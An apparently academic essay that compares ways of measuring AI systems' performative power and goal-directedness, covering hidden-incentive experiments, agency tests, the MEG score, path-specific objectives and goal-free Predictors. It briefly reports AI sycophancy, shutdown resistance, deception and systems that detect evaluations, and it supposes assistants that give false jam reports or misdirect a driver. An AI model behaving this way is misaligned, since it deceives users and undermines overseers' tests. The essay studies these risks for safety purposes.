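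Training can also reward effects that no one decided to reward. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards an answer for its effect on the rater. They describe sycophancy, which can harm vulnerable users by endorsing dangerous beliefs, as a present-day example of misalignment.

A goal-directed system can act on effects it foresees, including some that never occurred in training. An assistant asked to shorten its user's commute might work out that a false report of a jam would clear the road, even if nobody had ever rewarded it for a false report.

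### When the model is the actor

Hardt and colleagues ascribe performative power to the firm and treat each model it could deploy as one of its actions. A deployed model with a fixed rule can only follow that rule, and if we count that as its only action, P is zero. To assign the model its own P, we have to count the outputs it could produce through its interface, including those its rule never produces.

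If the firm could deploy a model that gives any of these outputs, the firm's P is at least as large as the model's. But Hardt and colleagues recommend listing only actions the firm might really take, and a model might produce outputs the firm never planned. In the earlier example with four commuters, P was 0.25 if the service could warn only about the bridge, and 0.5 if it could also warn about the tunnel. A firm that would never issue a false tunnel warning might report 0.25, although its model could issue one.

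There are also two sets of aims to investigate, the company's and the model's. The company may want accurate forecasts while the model pursues something else, or the company may want to steer drivers through a model that has no goal.

### The hidden-incentive experiments of 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that changing the training method can make a learner steer even if the stated objective stays the same. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A weak learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, so they built very simple environments in which any learner should be able to find the incentive.

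In one environment, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and each number averages zero. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected squared error for that step, which is 2 if both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first number at the next step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number therefore has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on that number and, from the second step on, none on the first number. A learner that minimises each step's error separately should not learn to do this, because the benefit comes one step later.

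The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that it was giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

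Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both environments. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this loop, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each learner was still trained only on its current reward. But a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer loop tended to keep the cooperators.

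Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that was also set to ignore future rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It explored so rarely that when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the time before as well, so it credited the present action with the benefit of the previous one. These runs used a specially chosen starting state and starting memory, without which the learner always defected.

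As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the future benefit of a learner's investment goes to another learner. This brought cooperation close to its normal level, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step.

Another experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, perhaps because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping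 did not help here. The audiences in the different copies drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so their results are not evidence of how strongly real recommenders change people. The results also required a nearly even mix of users at the start, and an audience whose makeup changed faster than users' interests. But companies can easily create a similar outer loop, as the team in the earlier example does when it tries five forecasts in live towns and keeps the most accurate.

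These learners were tiny compared with current systems. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite more recent evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems, including systems that resist shutdown when their objectives are incomplete. This evidence concerns goals more than gradual changes in an audience. They also cite systems that detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, which is a problem for every behavioural test of goals.

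### Would the policy change if its effects changed?

For Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

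0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. It should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

The mouse has to know about the change, for example from many trials under the new conditions. If the experimenter changes the ice only once, without warning, the mouse will probably move as before, and this is not evidence that it has no goal.

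A further experiment distinguishes an agent's goals from its means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, so it will stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore cut a variable's effects on everything that follows from it. If the policy still responds to changes in that variable, they treat the variable as something the agent values for its own sake.

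A thermostat fails the test, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if the heater now cooled the air. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. The same applies to most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer change after training ends. A language model with fixed weights is less clear, because it might change its actions if someone described the new situation in its instructions.

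The petrol forecast discussed earlier shows that a system can pass the test for being an agent without taking its own effect into account. A service that always publishes 50% fails the test because it does not adapt. But suppose the service retrains every month by copying the previous month's shortage rate. If drivers became less responsive, so that the chance of a shortage was 0.2 + 0.2θ, its forecast would fall from 50% to 25%, and it would pass as an agent.

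A better experiment would change drivers' responsiveness but keep the shortage rate at 50% whenever the forecast is 50%. A learner that only fits its data would then have no reason to move its forecast away from 50%. The table compares this learner with one that takes the effect of its own forecasts into account.

| Added chance of a shortage per point of forecast | Retraining service publishes | Learner that accounts for its effect publishes |
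|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The two differ only in the last two rows, because those are the only rows where steering improves accuracy. A tester who tried only weak responses would wrongly conclude that neither would ever steer.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right agents under several assumptions, including that agents behave optimally, which the retraining service does not do. They also describe cases where the method makes mistakes. It treats a person and a robot with the same goal as a single agent, and if the list of variables leaves out an agent's real goal, it labels the causes of that goal as goals.

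They use the same reasoning to question the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks. If the company fits the predictions to past clicks, a change in how users react to posts will change the predictions, and so change which posts the recommender shows. The recommender then adapts to its influence on users even though the incentive diagram shows no control incentive. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules for everything except the agent's decisions stay fixed when other rules change.

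### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, asks how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of utility the system could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how competent it is.
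2. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

As a formula,

MEG = max_m E[ Σ_D ( ln m(D | information) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here *m* ranges over the policies from step 1, D is a decision, n_D is its number of options, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. For a single decision, the policies in step 1 give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β measures competence. With β = ln 2, the probability of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log probability is

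0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MEG is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect, and multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. A tester who doesn't know the goal can choose some target variables, try every utility function that depends on them and take the highest score. This is useful for testing a recommender that may be changing its users' preferences in some unknown direction.

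MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where the actor has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares long. The longer goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well, and success is weaker evidence that the actor was aiming for the goal.

We can apply both tests to forecasters that Ana always obeys. She takes the tunnel if the forecaster predicts a jam on the bridge, and otherwise takes the bridge. It rains on half of all mornings. P is 1 in each row because some rule on the list of actions would change every one of her trips.

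| Forecaster | P | MEG towards Ana's road | Adapts if Ana starts doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts a jam whenever it rains | 1 | 0 | no |
| Has broken and always forecasts a jam | 1 | 0.69 | no |
| Chooses its forecasts to fill the tunnel | 1 | 0.69 | yes |

The first forecaster scores zero because a forecaster that preferred one road would make the same forecast in all weathers, and this one forecasts a jam on exactly half of all mornings. The broken forecaster gets the maximum score because its forecasts happen to match those of a system trying to fill the tunnel. The test by Kenton and colleagues distinguishes the last two forecasters because only one of them would change its forecasts if Ana did the opposite.

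MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG under changed conditions may help with such cases. That alone would not help here, because MEG gives the same score to a system that always achieves a goal and one that always does the reverse. They also mention a version in which a system that does worse than chance gets a negative score. Under that version, after Ana's reversal, the broken forecaster would score −0.69 for filling the tunnel, and the forecaster that adapts would still score 0.69.

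The choice of target variables can also reverse the result. If we include the weather as well as Ana's road, one possible goal is for her to take the tunnel on wet mornings and the bridge on dry ones. This goal predicts the first forecaster perfectly, so the forecaster's score rises from 0 to 0.69. In the extreme case, where the target variables are the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same information gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

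A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal, because the tester may have left out the variable that matters. One theorem reduces this problem for distant goals. If a system can affect next year's opinions only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's opinions as for next year's, so a tester could measure the score for tomorrow's opinions instead.

Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment. This is easy in a grid environment, but for a platform it would mean experimenting on users or accurately simulating their behaviour.

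### Removing the incentive but not the effect

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting the path should therefore remove the intention. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by changing how they score each action:

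score of action *a* = utility if the agent does *a*, but the delicate state is what it would have been under a default action

A delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Under this score, the agent earns nothing for changing the beliefs or for keeping them the same, so it has no reason to stop a user from changing her mind after hearing a good argument.

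The petrol forecast shows what can go wrong. Suppose the delicate state is whether a town has a shortage, and the default action is to forecast zero, which leads to shortages on 20% of days. The score treats that 20% as fixed, so the best forecast is 0.2. If the service then makes 0.2 its new default and repeats the calculation every month, it will publish the same sequence of forecasts as the retraining service, and shortages will rise towards 50% of days. The service causes this increase even though it never has a control incentive on shortages and its P from any given forecast is the same as before.

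Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate state may still systematically affect it. The design is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a hammer. The petrol market is clearly unstable, but they suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. They say that proving stability is an open problem.

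The default also affects which posts the system chooses. In the earlier example of a user whose mood depends on the posts she sees, the system chooses calm posts if the default is calm posts. If the default is angry posts, the score is calculated as if she were already angry. Angry posts then earn 8 clicks and calm ones 3, so the system keeps showing angry posts.

The score is also hard to calculate, because nobody observes what the user would have believed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers must rely on a model of how people respond.

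### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers hope to build AI systems without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency requires goals as well as intelligence and the means to act. It proposes "Scientist AI", a system designed to have no goals and only limited means to act, but concedes that agentic behaviour could still arise in unexpected ways.

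Bengio and colleagues develop the proposal into a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its training is "consequence-invariant", meaning no update may depend on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. They also label most text as something a particular source said. A sentence such as "I don't want to be switched off" then becomes evidence about its writer rather than a pattern for the Predictor to imitate.

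They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such Predictors should be very rare among all possible ones, and training never directly rewards the coordination. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions about how rare such Predictors are and how training works.

This argument resembles the counting arguments about POWER, and Thorstad's objection to those applies here too. Rarity among the possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce if training does not select among them evenly. Bengio and colleagues can reply that their bound depends explicitly on an assumption about training, and that fitting fixed data gives no direct reason to search for the dangerous cases. The reply is reasonable, but engineers would have to check the assumption for an actual system. The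 paper states what the labelling of text must achieve but does not give a complete method for doing it.

An honest prediction can also cause harm by changing what people do. The design's guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely harm is if the system publishes an answer than if it stays silent. Suppose the probability of a petrol shortage is 20% if the system stays silent and 50% if it publishes a forecast of 50%. Publishing raises the odds of a shortage from 0.25 to 1, so the log-odds rise by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the maximum permitted increase is 1, the system withholds the forecast. A service that only retrains has no such check. The guardrail works only if someone has listed shortages as a harm and the Predictor estimates their probability well.

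Selection can bring back an incentive that training excluded. If a company releases several Predictors and keeps the one whose forecasts earn the most money, it has added an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that deployment results never influence which Predictors are chosen later. This rule applies to the company as well as the software, and competition may make it hard to follow.

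A predictor can also be part of an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will find no incentive to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together try to influence it. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor in an agentic system. They would put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, and have the guardrail check its actions. For an agentic program that proposes installing a software patch, *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor's forecast of the consequences with independent verification and operational controls.

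The guarantees also don't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, or deliberate misuse. A government that wanted to empty a city could use a perfectly disinterested Predictor to find out which announcement would do it. Even though the Predictor would have no goal of its own, it would give the government a more reliable way to achieve its goal.

### Four combinations of power and goals

A system can have either a high P or a goal without the other. P averages over the whole population, so regulators could most easily overlook a system with a goal and a low P, such as an assistant that misdirects only the mayor's driver. A low P may also be temporary, since a service can gain users and a goal-directed system may have reason to seek more influence.

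| Case | Example | Danger | Measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High P, no goal | A petrol forecast that retrains every month | Shortages rise although nobody wants them | P for the capacity, and the average causal effect of the current forecast for the harm |
| High P, with a goal | A recommender that earns more clicks from angry users | It makes many users angry because this pays | P for the reach, and a control incentive followed by a test of whether its posts change when anger stops paying |
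| Low P, with a goal | An assistant that tries to misdirect the mayor's driver | One person's behaviour has large consequences | P for that driver alone, and MEG with the driver's route as the target |
| Low P, no goal | A traffic forecast with ten readers in a large city | Little at present, but more if many drivers adopt it | P, measured again as the number of readers grows |
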